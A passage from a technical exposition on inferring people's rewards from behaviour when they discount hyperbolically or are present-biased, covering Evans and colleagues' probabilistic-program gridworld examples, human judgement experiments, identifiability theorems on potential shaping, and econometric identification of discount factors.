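Evans and colleagues wrote their agents in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models. A program can make random draws and weight the results, and WebPPL then computes the probability of each output. Their method uses this for both planning and inference. The planning program draws an action at random and weights it by exp(α × value), which yields the softmax rule. An outer program for inference draws rewards, discounting and noise from the prior, builds the corresponding agent, weights it by the probability that it would have taken the observed actions, and returns its parameters.

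The modeller therefore never has to derive a formula for the likelihood. Any bias she can write into the planning program also enters the inference, and she can add a new one by changing a few lines. A method built around the equations of optimal planning might require a new algorithm for each bias.

The computation is simple. Evans and colleagues replaced each continuous quantity with a grid of values and calculated the posterior exactly by going through every combination. Dynamic programming reduces the computation needed for planning by storing the value of each situation the first time the program computes it. For example, an agent that can step left, step right or stay put on a line has 2,187 possible sequences of seven moves, but it makes its choices at only 49 combinations of place and time, so a program that stores its results has far less to compute.

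Storing results doesn't reduce the number of possible agents. With ten values for each unknown, five unknowns make 100,000 agents and eight make 100 million, each with its own plans to compute. The published examples therefore have only a handful of unknowns and a few dozen states.

### Temptation on the way to a cafe

The main example is a gridworld, a map of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time, looking for somewhere to eat. It can go to a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a donut chain. One agent, Alice, takes the shortest route towards the cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. Another, Beth, takes a longer route that avoids this shop and reaches the cafe.

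Alice's path is inefficient whatever she wanted. If she wanted a donut, the donut shop's other branch was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept going. A naive agent would take this path if it preferred the cafe from a distance but the donut when it was next door to the shop. Beth's detour makes sense for a sophisticated agent that foresees this temptation.

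Each restaurant gives an immediate reward on arrival, which is how good the food tastes, and a delayed reward one step later, which is how the person feels afterwards. The same map appears in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. In the book's version, the nearer donut shop is four steps from the start and the tempting one is five steps away. The cafe is seven steps away by the direct route and nine by the detour.

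Suppose a donut gives a utility of 10 immediately and −10 one step later, the cafe gives −10 and then 20, and k = 1. Without discounting, the donut is worth 0 and the cafe 10. The table shows their discounted values, which leave out the small penalty for walking.

| | Donut | Cafe, direct route | Cafe, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.33 (nearer shop) | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Next to the tempting shop | 1.67 | 1.50 | – |

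Alice sets off for the cafe, which looks nearly three times as good to her as a donut, but changes her mind one step from a donut shop. Beth knows that she would do the same, so she expects the direct route to end with a donut. She takes the detour because she values it at 0.82, compared with 0.33 for the nearer donut shop. The same rewards and discount curve explain both paths.

This would not have worked with a single reward for each restaurant. At k = 1, Beth takes the detour rather than visit the nearer donut shop only if the cafe is worth more than twice as much as a donut. But she needs the detour only if she would give in on the direct route, and she would give in only if the cafe is worth less than twice as much. Separating the rewards lets the model represent food that is very attractive at close range but poor value overall.

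Even so, Alice's path tightly constrains the rewards. If the cafe's delayed reward were below about 14.3 in this example, she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if it were above about 20.8, she would have walked past the tempting one. When Evans and colleagues ran their inference on her path, they likewise found that either her choices were very noisy, or she was naive and valued the cafe only somewhat more than the donut shop.

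The narrowness of this band also counts against the explanation. A learner that started by treating all delayed rewards from 0 to 40 as equally likely would expect only about one in six naive agents to behave like Alice. Bayesian inference gives less support to a hypothesis when many of the reward values it allows predict different behaviour, so an explanation that works for a wider range of rewards can become more probable.

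### False beliefs and a minority choice

Beth's detour can be explained without present bias if the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it. On the online book's map, the detour runs right past the noodle shop, so she may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and carried on to the cafe. Evans and colleagues let the learner consider this possibility by treating her beliefs as unknown too.

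In the resulting posterior, what her route implies about her tastes depends on her beliefs. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, her route is most plausible when she likes noodles a lot, since otherwise she would have had no reason to go that way. If she thought it was closed, her taste for noodles would not affect her route, so we can't infer that taste from the route.

If she took the detour to avoid temptation, the cafe must be worth enough to her to justify the walk. At a low value, she would have gone straight to a donut shop, however steeply she discounted. But the value can't be very high relative to k, the steepness of her discounting, or she could have trusted herself on the direct route. As in the gym example, only some combinations of reward and discounting can explain her choice.

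In the last example, the learner sees one agent choose three times. The agent goes to the donut chain twice and to the cafe once, taking Beth's detour on the cafe visit. A learner that only counted visits would conclude that the agent prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59, with a margin of 0.05, that it prefers the cafe.

Someone who prefers the cafe but is present-biased will often end up with a donut, so the two donut visits are only weak evidence against a preference for the cafe. Taking the longest route to the cafe is stronger evidence for that preference, because someone who prefers donuts has little reason to do it. A model without time inconsistency has to treat the detour as noise, and because it infers so much noise, it can predict little about what the agent will do next.

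A probability of 0.59 is close to a coin toss, so it gives an assistant little basis for choosing this agent's lunch. The probability also depends on the prior, and it rose when Evans and colleagues assigned a lower prior probability to high noise. The example therefore supports only the conclusion that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one.

### A task left until the last moment

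A procrastination example shows how the inference develops as evidence comes in. Evans and colleagues first used it in *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (autumn 2015). A friend asks you for comments on a paper that he will submit in eight days. You can promise to help, but each day the promise remains open lowers your utility very slightly. Writing the comments lowers it by 1, and from then until the deadline you receive a reward R each day for having helped.

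A time-consistent person who chooses without noise either helps promptly or never promises. With eight days to go, she helps if R is above about 1/6. A naive person may promise, expecting to do the work tomorrow, and then put it off every day, which leaves her worse off than if she had never promised.

The learner sees someone immediately promise to help and then do nothing for a week. If it assumes time consistency, it infers a low R, meaning that she cares little about helping, and very noisy choices, because the promise was pointless. If it allows for naive discounting, it infers a somewhat higher R, since steep discounting explains part of the delay, but the estimate is still low. Even after allowing for bias, a person who never helps probably doesn't care very much about helping.

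The online book has a version in which the person eventually does the work. She has a ten-day deadline, doing the task lowers her utility by 1, and each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. The learner compares 200 possible agents, which combine eight rewards, five levels of noise and five values of k, with k = 0 representing a time-consistent person. All the agents that discount are assumed to be naive. For comparison, a second learner includes only the 40 agents with k = 0.

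Both models are updated as she keeps waiting. With two days left, the time-consistent model assigns a probability close to 1 that the reward is smaller than the cost, and a probability of only 0.005 that she will do the task at the last minute. The model that allows for discounting puts the probability that she will do it at about 0.2. This is no higher because she might really not care, or might discount so steeply that she won't do the work even then.

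When she then does the work, the time-consistent model has to revise nearly all its estimates. It now infers that the reward is far greater than the cost, and that she is so erratic that she missed a good option day after day. The other model raises its estimate of the reward and hardly changes its estimate of her noise. Most people who have watched a student meet a deadline would find the second explanation more plausible, but the example is a simulation of one invented person, so it can't show how common such people are.

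### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues tested whether their model's inferences were reasonable by asking people to explain the same behaviour. They assumed that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the agent was fully informed, and they had already watched it go to the cafe twice. They rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. Evans and colleagues drew these from the most common explanations in a pilot study. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice's path and avoiding temptation for Beth's. Alternatives such as wanting variety, enjoying a long walk or simply preferring donuts got lower ratings.

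The second experiment left out this background. There were no earlier visits to the cafe, the agent might be misinformed, and the two donut shops might differ in quality. This time people wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's, and Evans and colleagues sorted these into categories that matched parts of the model. Two of the categories were that Alice didn't know the nearer donut shop was open and that she liked the farther one better.

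In this experiment, people mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because that explanation requires a narrow range of rewards, and its three most likely explanations matched people's for both paths. This is the paper's best evidence that people reason somewhat as the model does, because the match extends to when not to infer a bias.

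In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut visits and one cafe visit, and judged which place the agent preferred. Of these, 54% chose the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but the match is weak because the result is also compatible with an even split. This is true with either the margin of 7 percentage points they report or the usual 95% margin, which would be about 14 points for 27 people out of 50.

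The two percentages also measure different things. If all 50 people had thought the cafe was 59% likely to be the favourite, as the model did, and had named the likelier option, 100% would have named the cafe. The experiment does provide evidence against the idea that people infer preferences by counting choices, since nearly everyone would then have named the donut shop.

### Human judgement as a yardstick

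Agreement with people is a poor test of whether an inference is correct. Alice is fictional, so there is no fact about what she wanted, and the experiments could only compare the inferences with people's opinions. Those opinions may also depend on what the shops sold, because in stories about donuts and vegetarian food the donut is usually the temptation. People might have explained the same paths differently if the shops had sold books and records.

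In the first two experiments, people favoured temptation as the explanation if they had watched the agent choose the cafe twice, and favoured other explanations if they hadn't. This earlier knowledge works like the learner's prior, so an algorithm that copies people's judgements will inherit that prior, including any tendency to see weakness of will in someone who simply likes donuts.

Judging a system by its agreement with people also can't show that it understands anyone better than people do. Evans and colleagues hope that such systems will eventually help with decisions too complicated for people to make well, but human judges would be least reliable on those decisions. Their two priorities for future work were to find another standard and more realistic applications.

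Each of the obvious alternatives has a weakness. Researchers can simulate agents whose rewards they know, but this tests the method only on the kinds of agents they thought to simulate. They can ask people what they want, but people often can't put numbers on their preferences, which is one reason to learn from behaviour. They can also test how well a model predicts choices it hasn't seen. This can expose a bad model, as in the procrastination example, but it can't distinguish the naive gym member from the one who likes owning the card unless the new choices are of a different kind.

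### Later work on imperfect planners

Later researchers have mostly kept the idea of inferring a person's limitations along with her goals, but have modeled different ones. The online book adds a planning bound, a number of steps beyond which the agent ignores all rewards. Like a naive discounter, such an agent keeps revising its plans and mispredicts what it will do later.

In one of the book's examples, an agent can choose chocolate or try an unknown option. It believes the unknown option has a 30% chance of always giving champagne, worth 20, and a 70% chance of always giving nothing. It chooses chocolate. If it plans optimally with ten choices ahead of it, chocolate must be worth at least 16 to it, because finding champagne would have let it have champagne all ten times. If it looks only one step ahead, chocolate need only be worth 6. An agent that discounts future rewards might also decline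 to explore, so short-sighted planning and discounting are competing explanations for this choice.

Jacob (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treats the amount of computation a person puts into a decision as a hidden variable and infers it together with the person's goals. In tests on people's routes, utterances and chess moves, the method did at least as well as models that treat all error as softmax noise, and the computation budgets it inferred were related to the players' skill and the difficulty of the task. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, went further and asked whether a learner could discover the biases from data without a modeller specifying them.

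People may also plan badly because they are still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer a person's preferences by watching choices that improve with experience. They prove that some methods can recover the preferences under particular assumptions about how the person improves, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. Evans and colleagues' agents can learn facts about the world, such as whether a shop is open, but a naive agent never learns that it is naive.

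In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) infer a single reward function together with how far ahead people look, which can change from moment to moment. To test the method, they recorded 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and used existing recordings of 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

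The method builds on adversarial IRL, which trains one network to distinguish human actions from a program's and uses what that network learns as the reward for training the program. Kim and colleagues train several such programs on the same reward. Each program adds up the rewards over its own number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the rewards after that. They then fit another network that weights each program in each situation by how well that program predicts what people do there.

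On held-out road layouts and traffic scenarios, the method's most probable action matched the player's 64.7% of the time in the pedestrian task, compared with 54.9% for ordinary adversarial IRL. In the highway task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. The inferred planning depth also correlated with players' self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity, which suggests that it reflects the player's traits as well as the road scenario.

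The better model of planning improved the predictions, but it learned a reward consistent with the one ordinary adversarial IRL had found, so standard IRL did not get the reward badly wrong in these tasks. This may not hold for smoking or saving, because Kim and colleagues' highway drivers looked between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead, and the method has no variable for whether people foresee their own lapses.

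## What behaviour leaves open about rewards when the discounting is known

The learner in the last section had to infer rewards, discounting, foresight and noise together. Suppose it is now given the discount function, the noise parameter α and whether the agent is naive or sophisticated, along with enough observations to establish the exact probability of every action in every state. Even then it can't determine the rewards, and two reward functions that fit the behaviour perfectly may imply different conclusions about what is best for the person.

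### One missing number per state

Softmax choice depends only on differences in value between actions. If every action in a state becomes worth 5 more, each term in the softmax formula is multiplied by the same factor, exp(5α), and the probabilities do not change. We can therefore infer from the policy how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good it is to be in that state.

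Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) calculate in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that knowing the policy still leaves n unknowns in the rewards, one for each of the n states. With k actions in each state, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved a version of this result in 2002 for the choice models used in economics.

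### Potential shaping for exponential agents

For an exponential discounter, a simple formula gives the reward functions that the learner can't tell apart. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 under the name potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, with 0 for the end of the episode. Then change the rewards to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

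where s′ is the next state. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. Seen from the moment of entry, the loss is worth γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. All that remains is −Φ(s) for the current state, which is the same for every action there.

The gym problem illustrates this. Its rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for the enjoyment one step later and 0 for going home. For an exponential discounter with γ = 1/2, a potential of 30 in the state where the enjoyment arrives and 0 elsewhere lowers the reward for the enjoyment from 30 to 0 and raises the reward for exercising from −16 to −16 + 15 = −1. The reward for buying stays at −1. Under both sets of rewards, exercising is worth −1 on the day and buying is worth −1 at the start, so the agent behaves identically.

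This ambiguity is harmless if the learner uses the rewards in the same environment with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in this case all the reward functions compatible with a softmax agent's policy rank all policies the same way. They also proved that the rankings can differ if the discount factor changes. In the gym example, the undiscounted total for buying and exercising is 13 under the original rewards and −2 under the shaped ones.

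A learner studying an exponential discounter may never need to change the discount factor, but one studying a present-biased person usually needs to change the discounting. This is because the obvious question is what she would prefer if she were choosing well in advance, and that preference gives the present no extra weight.

### Naive and sophisticated potential shaping

Skalse and Abate extended potential shaping to other discount functions by defining it through its effect on the agent's action values. Two reward functions differ by naive potential shaping if, in every state, the naive agent's action values under one equal those under the other minus some number Φ(s). Sophisticated potential shaping is defined in the same way, using the sophisticated agent's values. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions give a naive agent the same softmax policy if and only if they differ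 by naive potential shaping. The same result holds for a sophisticated agent and sophisticated potential shaping.

These definitions would be empty if no such pairs existed. Skalse and Abate therefore also proved that, in any episodic environment, every reward function has a shaped partner for every choice of potentials. They construct the partner by backward induction. In states with one step left, the new reward for each action is the old reward minus Φ(s). In earlier states, where the later rewards are already fixed, it is

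R₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s) − C₂(s, a)

Here Q₁ is the action's old value. C₂ is the expected value, under the new rewards, of what the agent believes it will do next, with discounting that starts one step away. (The formula printed in their proof adds the last term, but their definitions require subtracting it.)

The same potentials can be applied to the gym problem under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. The calculation starts at the last step, where the reward for enjoyment falls to 0. Exercising was worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 on the day, so its new reward is −1. These new rewards match those in the exponential case so far, because both agents give the next step a weight of 1/2.

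The difference appears one step earlier, at the start. Under the original rewards, the naive agent values exercising at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 from there, so it plans to exercise, and buying is worth −1 + 2 = 1. Under the new rewards, it values exercising at −1/2, so it plans to go home, which is worth 0. To keep buying worth 1, its reward must rise from −1 to 1.

The two reward functions are therefore (buy −1, exercise −16, enjoy 30) and (buy 1, exercise −1, enjoy 0). Under either one, a naive agent values buying at 1 and, once it has the membership, exercising at −1, so its policy is the same for both at any noise level. Without discounting, the best plan under the first is to buy and exercise, for a total of 13. Under the second, it is to buy and go home, which gives 1, while exercising as well gives 0.

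Both agents here are naive and have the same discount function, so a learner that knows this function can't rule out either one. The learner could have ruled out the card-lover of the last section, who behaved like a naive agent without discounting at all.

A sophisticated agent has a different partner reward function, (buy −1, exercise −1, enjoy 0), which without discounting favours going straight home. The agent knows it will go home, so the value of exercising doesn't affect its decision to buy, and the reward for buying stays at −1.

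### Why there is no general formula

With exponential discounting, a state's value one step in advance is always γ times its value on arrival. If shaping lowers the value on arrival by Φ(s), it lowers the value one step in advance by γΦ(s), whatever the agent plans to do in that state. Under other discount functions, the two values can change separately. In the gym example, the value of exercising stayed at −1 on the day, but its value one step earlier fell from 2 to −1/2.

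Other choices of potential give further reward functions that produce the same naive policy. These are some of them, if going home is always worth 0:

| Enjoy | Exercise | Buy | Undiscounted total, buy and exercise | Undiscounted total, buy and go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −16 | −1 | 13 | −1 |
| 12 | −7 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −12 | 5 | 1 | −6 | 1 |

In the last row, exercise brings immediate pleasure and a later penalty. If the enjoyment is above 6, the agent plans at the start to exercise, and the reward for buying must fall by 1/12 for each extra unit of enjoyment. If it is below 6, the agent plans to go home, and the reward for buying stays at 1. A single formula in the potentials can't cover both cases, because the adjustment depends on which plan looks best. A longer problem may have many such switches, which backward induction handles one state at a time.

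For resolute agents, Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which reward functions fit the same behaviour. A resolute agent may value the same action differently at different times, but a reward function can't depend on time. A shift in these values that the learner wouldn't detect may therefore not correspond to any reward function.

### Two theorems about changing the discount function

Skalse and Abate then asked whether rewards learned under one discount function can predict behaviour under another. Their Theorem 8 covers any two softmax agents, whether naive, sophisticated or resolute, whose discount functions differ at some delay short enough to occur in an environment with the given number of states. For any such pair, there is an episodic environment in which every reward function has an alternative that leaves the first agent's policy unchanged but changes the second agent's. If the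 first agent's discounting isn't exponential, the alternative can also be chosen so that an exponential discounter's best policy changes.

The environment in the proof has a single real choice, between stopping immediately and going down a chain of states. Suppose a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 can have a reward of 5 now or 40 after nine steps. It gives the later reward a weight of 1/10, so it compares 5 with 4. If the immediate reward is reduced by 5 and the later one by 50, the agent compares 0 with −1. The difference is still 1, so it stops just as often. But an agent that didn't discount would wait for the 40 in the first case and stop in the second to avoid losing 10.

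Theorem 9 extends the result from this purpose-built environment to every episodic environment in which the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state other than the end. It needs a stronger condition on the discount functions, which must give the next step different weights relative to the present. Then for every reward function there is another that leaves the first agent's behaviour unchanged but changes the second agent's policy. This other reward function can also change an exponential discounter's best policy, provided that γ differs from the first agent's weight on the next step. For a quasi-hyperbolic person, that weight is βδ, whereas her preferences from a distance use δ, so the condition holds whenever she has any present bias.

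The proof of Theorem 9 changes the rewards without changing the agent's behaviour. It takes the first state that the agent can steer towards or away from, adds x to the reward for entering it, and subtracts x/d(1) from the reward for leaving it by any route, where d(1) is the weight on the next step. On entering, the agent values the later loss at x, which exactly cancels the gain. Once there, it loses x/d(1) whichever route it takes, so its choices there don't change either.

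In the gym problem with k = 1, let x be 14. The reward for buying becomes −1 + 14 = 13. The rewards for both ways of leaving the gym fall by 28, to −44 for exercising and −28 for going home. The enjoyment is still 30. On the day, a naive or sophisticated agent compares −44 + 15 = −29 with −28, a difference of −1, as before. At the start, the naive agent still values buying at 1 and the sophisticated one at −1. The resolute agent's policy doesn't change either. Without discounting, though, these changes lower the total reward for buying and exercising by 14, from 13 to −1, so the best plan is to go straight home.

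Therefore, even if a learner finds rewards that perfectly explain a person's behaviour, it may not be able to infer from them what she would do if she discounted differently, or what she should do by the standards of a more patient self. More records of the same behaviour won't help, since the learner already knows her complete policy.

### How strange the partners can be

The theorems apply whatever the true reward function is, because every reward function has a misleading counterpart. But they show only that the counterpart exists, and it may be implausible. For example, no real gym resembles one that gives new members 14 units of pleasure and then takes away 28 whether or not they exercise.

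The partner often has to be extreme when the two discount functions are close. For example, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.51 weights the next step almost as the hyperbolic agent does, and its best plan under the original gym rewards is to go home. A hidden loan changes its valuation of buying by only 2% of the loan. Reversing the plan therefore takes a loan of more than 50 units, with the agent paying first and getting the money back later, although none of the original rewards is larger than 30. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even a tiny change in an exponential agent's discount factor can make a learner fail in the worst case, but their result places no limit on the size of the rewards. A learner given such a limit would be much safer against small changes.

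Skalse and Abate point out that assumptions about the true rewards must also restrict the reward functions the learner considers. Otherwise, the learner may still settle on a different reward function that explains the behaviour equally well. The ambiguity disappears if, for instance, the learner considers only reward functions that reward a single transition from one state to another, because no two of these differ by ordinary potential shaping.

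In the gym problem, much weaker knowledge can be enough. Suppose the learner knows that going home has reward 0 and buying a membership has reward −1. If the agent is naive, only the original reward function, (−1, −16, 30), then fits the policy. An agent who dislikes paying but buys anyway must have planned to exercise, and the strength of her wish to buy shows how good she thought the plan was.

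The learner gains nothing new from the same facts if the agent is sophisticated. Such an agent expects to go home, and the learner already knows from its policy that buying is worth −1 to it. The enjoyment could be 30 or 0, provided the effort changes to match. In this example, the learner can infer what the agent wanted from a naive agent's mistaken forecast, but not from a sophisticated agent's correct one. Sophisticated agents that foresee their own noise are a partial exception, because their decision to buy depends slightly on what exercise would bring.

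A general preference for simple explanations can lead a learner to the wrong rewards. The rewards (1, −1, 0) are smaller in magnitude than (−1, −16, 30), and fewer of them differ from zero. A learner that favoured smaller rewards or more zeros would choose (1, −1, 0), which implies that the naive agent was right to skip the gym.

### A second environment

The theorems assume that the learner observes the agent in only one environment. The learner might also observe the naive agent at a gym where the enjoyment comes two steps after exercising instead of one, and the extra step brings no reward. Exercising would then be worth −16 + 30/3 = −6 on the day under the first reward function, but still −1 under the second, which has no enjoyment to delay. With α = 1, an agent with the first reward function would exercise on about 0.25% of its visits, and an agent with the second on about 27%.

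The first agent also buys less often than the second, 27% of the time compared with 73%. At the start, the first agent now values exercising at −16/2 + 30/4 = −0.5, so it plans to go home and values buying at −1. The second still values buying at 1.

The longer delay separates all the reward functions in the table above. If the enjoyment is e, exercising at the second gym is worth −1 − e/6, so the frequency of exercise determines e. This also works for a sophisticated agent, because naive and sophisticated agents face the same choice once they have the membership.

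Not every change of environment is informative, however. The longer delay doesn't reveal the hidden loan of 14, because the agent still receives the 14 on buying and owes the 28 one step later, so agents with and without the loan again behave identically at the second gym. The learner could reveal the loan by putting an empty step between the purchase and the first visit. The 28 is then two steps away from the purchase and feels like 28/3, about 9.3, so it no longer cancels the 14. With α = 1, a naive agent buys 76% of the time without the loan and 99.7% of the time with it. This assumes that the 14 comes with the purchase itself. If it came on entering the gym, one step later, it would feel like only 14/2 = 7 at the time of purchase, less than the charge, and the agent would buy only 24% of the time, which would also reveal the loan.

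### What is known for exponential agents

Cao and colleagues worked out when the policies from two environments are enough to determine the rewards of softmax agents that discount exponentially, up to an added constant. The agents must have the same rewards but may differ in their discount factors, or in how their actions affect what happens next. In each environment, every choice of potentials gives a change to the rewards that leaves behaviour unaffected. The two policies are enough if the only changes that leave behaviour unaffected in both environments are those that add the same constant to every reward.

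This condition is hard to check directly, and Cao and colleagues didn't check it in their experiments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test on a matrix built from the discount factors and transition probabilities. The rewards are identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank (its number of linearly independent columns) is one less than twice the number of states. They also extended the test to more than two environments and to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which leave fewer unknowns.

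Rolland and colleagues also found a case where no number of environments is enough to fully identify the reward. This happens when some part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that depends only on its own past. A learner can't discover how much someone dislikes rain from choices that have no effect on the rain. This doesn't matter for predicting those choices, because a dislike that applies equally to every option doesn't change which one the person picks. Rolland and colleagues therefore give conditions under which a reward that isn't fully identified still leads to the best policy in a new environment.

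Cao and colleagues proved that one environment with a deadline can be used instead of two environments if the rewards don't change over time, the reward at the end is known and the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects. The learner then sees the agent in the same state with different amounts of time left, and the changes in the agent's behaviour help to separate immediate rewards from later ones. This comparison isn't possible in Skalse and Abate's episodic environments, where the agent never returns to a state within an episode.

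Cao and colleagues warn that even when these conditions hold, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the rewards if the equations are nearly redundant, as when two environments are almost the same. The choice of environments therefore matters. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose. It first watches the expert in each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one where it should learn the most from another demonstration. In their experiments, it learned rewards that worked as well across environments as those from the comparison methods, with up to five times fewer demonstrations.

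All these results are for agents that discount exponentially or not at all. The rank test works because each environment gives linear equations for the missing numbers for these agents. A naive agent's equations aren't linear, since they change form whenever a different plan becomes the best one, as happened in the gym problem when the enjoyment passed 6. The second gym shows that the approach can still succeed for a naive agent, but it is an open question how many environments it would need in general, and of what kind. The agent would also have to stay the same from one environment to the next, and a naive person who noticed that she never went to the first gym might no longer be naive at the second.

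## Recovering discount factors from choice data

A person's discount function is rarely known in advance, so a learner has to estimate it from the same choices it uses to infer her rewards. Most research on this problem comes from economics. A government, for example, needs to know how households discount before it can predict whether they would respond more to cheaper solar panels or to a subsidy paid over many years.

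The economists' version of IRL is estimating *dynamic discrete choice models*. These have the same parts as an MDP, but a utility for each action in each state replaces the reward. Researchers usually assume that the person's unobserved random tastes for the actions follow the type 1 extreme value distribution. The choice probabilities then follow the softmax formula with α = 1, and the utilities are measured in units of the scale of those tastes.

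Researchers also tend to set the utility of one reference action to zero in every state, which fixes the one number per state that softmax choices leave undetermined. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, warn that this assumption can change the model's predictions about how people would react to a new policy, even though choice data alone can't refute it.

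For a sophisticated person with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the choice probabilities in state s satisfy

log[P(a | s)/P(r | s)] = u(s, a) + βδ × (E[W(s′) | a] − E[W(s′) | r])

Here r is the reference action and W is the value of the next state, discounted by δ alone. The left side is the log odds of choosing a over r, which the researcher can calculate from the data. The right side combines the utility of the action with the value of its consequences, and the researcher knows neither.

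### Any discount factors can fit the choices

John Rust showed in 1994 that choice data don't determine an exponential discounter's discount factor, and Magnac and Thesmar worked out in 2002 how much the data leave undetermined. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extended Rust's result to present bias by showing that for any assumed β and δ, exactly one set of utilities reproduces the choice probabilities perfectly.

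The proof constructs these utilities by backward induction:

1. In the last period there is no future, so the log odds equal the utilities.
2. These utilities give the value of arriving in each state in the last period.
3. One period earlier, the log odds equal the utility plus βδ times a difference in future value. Step 2 and the assumed β and δ give the second term. Subtracting it from the log odds leaves the utility.
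4. The utilities, the assumed δ and the observed choices then give the value of each state in this period, and the researcher repeats step 3 for the period before.

Nothing in this procedure can fail, because the utility in step 3 can take whatever value makes the equation balance.

Suppose a woman decides in week 1 whether to exercise and in week 2 whether to join a hike. Exercise will certainly make her fit. When fit, she joins 88% of the time, so her log odds are 2 and the hike is worth 2 to her. When unfit, she joins half the time, so it is worth 0. Allowing for her random tastes, having the choice to hike is worth log(1 + e²) = 2.13 if she is fit and log 2 = 0.69 if she isn't, a difference of 1.43. In week 1 she exercises 27% of the time, so her log odds are −1 and the utility of exercise must be −1 − 1.43βδ.

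| Assumed βδ | Utility of exercise |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.72 |
| 0.9 | −2.29 |

Her behaviour would be exactly the same whether she found exercise mildly unpleasant and didn't care about next week at all, or found it more than twice as unpleasant and cared about next week a great deal.

### Variables that change only the future

The researcher needs a variable that changes the woman's prospects without changing how exercise feels today. The assumption that a variable does this is an *exclusion restriction*. Suppose that in some weeks the hike passes a summit that only fit walkers can reach, and that she knows the route a week ahead. In those weeks she joins 95% of the time if she is fit, and still half the time if she isn't. Being fit is then worth 2.36 more than being unfit, a difference 0.92 larger than for an ordinary hike. If she exercises in 40% of the weeks before a summit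 hike, her log odds of exercising are 0.61 higher than before an ordinary hike, so βδ is 0.61/0.92, or about 0.665. The utility of exercise is then about −1.95.

The calculation assumes that the prospect of next week's summit doesn't make today's exercise less tiring. If looking forward to the summit made training more fun, the researcher would mistake that enjoyment for patience.

Applied researchers have used many such variables. Abbring and Daljord cite a study of solar panels in which subsidy schemes changed households' later income but not the cost of installation. They also cite a study of game consoles in which buyers expected more or better games to come out later. Magnac and Thesmar's earlier exclusion restriction held fixed the difference in value between two whole sequences of choices, but researchers seldom have any intuition about that difference.

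Even a valid restriction may leave more than one possible discount factor. Suppose that a change brings a gain of 1 next period and a loss of 1 in the period after. An exponential discounter values it at δ − δ², which is 0.21 for both δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.7. The more patient person values the gain more but also minds the loss more, and here the two effects cancel. Abbring and Daljord proved that, in general, one restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values if the researcher rules out values very close to 1.

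Present bias leaves two unknowns, β and δ, so the researcher needs at least two restrictions. Abbring and colleagues showed that each restriction gives a polynomial equation in βδ and δ whose coefficients come entirely from the data. In a problem with T periods, a restriction in period t gives a polynomial of degree T − t. If the two polynomials share no factor, the number of common solutions is at most the product of their degrees. With ten periods and restrictions in the first two, that is at most 9 × 8 = 72 pairs of β and δ, though many may have impossible values. If no pair is possible, the researcher can reject the model, which they could not do without the restrictions.

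Separating β from δ requires at least three periods. The second-period choice reveals only the product βδ, as in the hiking example. In the first period, the woman also cares how her next self will trade off periods 2 and 3. That self will give period 3 a weight of βδ relative to period 2, but she would prefer a weight of δ. The first-period equation therefore contains δ separately from β.

Abbring and colleagues apply their method to margarine purchases. They assume that a household's enjoyment of a brand depends on that brand's price and on which brand the household bought last, but not on the current prices of rival brands. Those prices help predict future prices, which matter to a shopper who expects to become loyal to whatever she buys. A shopper who thought only about today would ignore the rivals' prices when choosing between this brand and a spread other than margarine. The model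 has 120 states, so two restrictions could leave as many as 14,400 solutions, but the data provide 3,400 usable pairs of states.

### The product is easier to estimate than its factors

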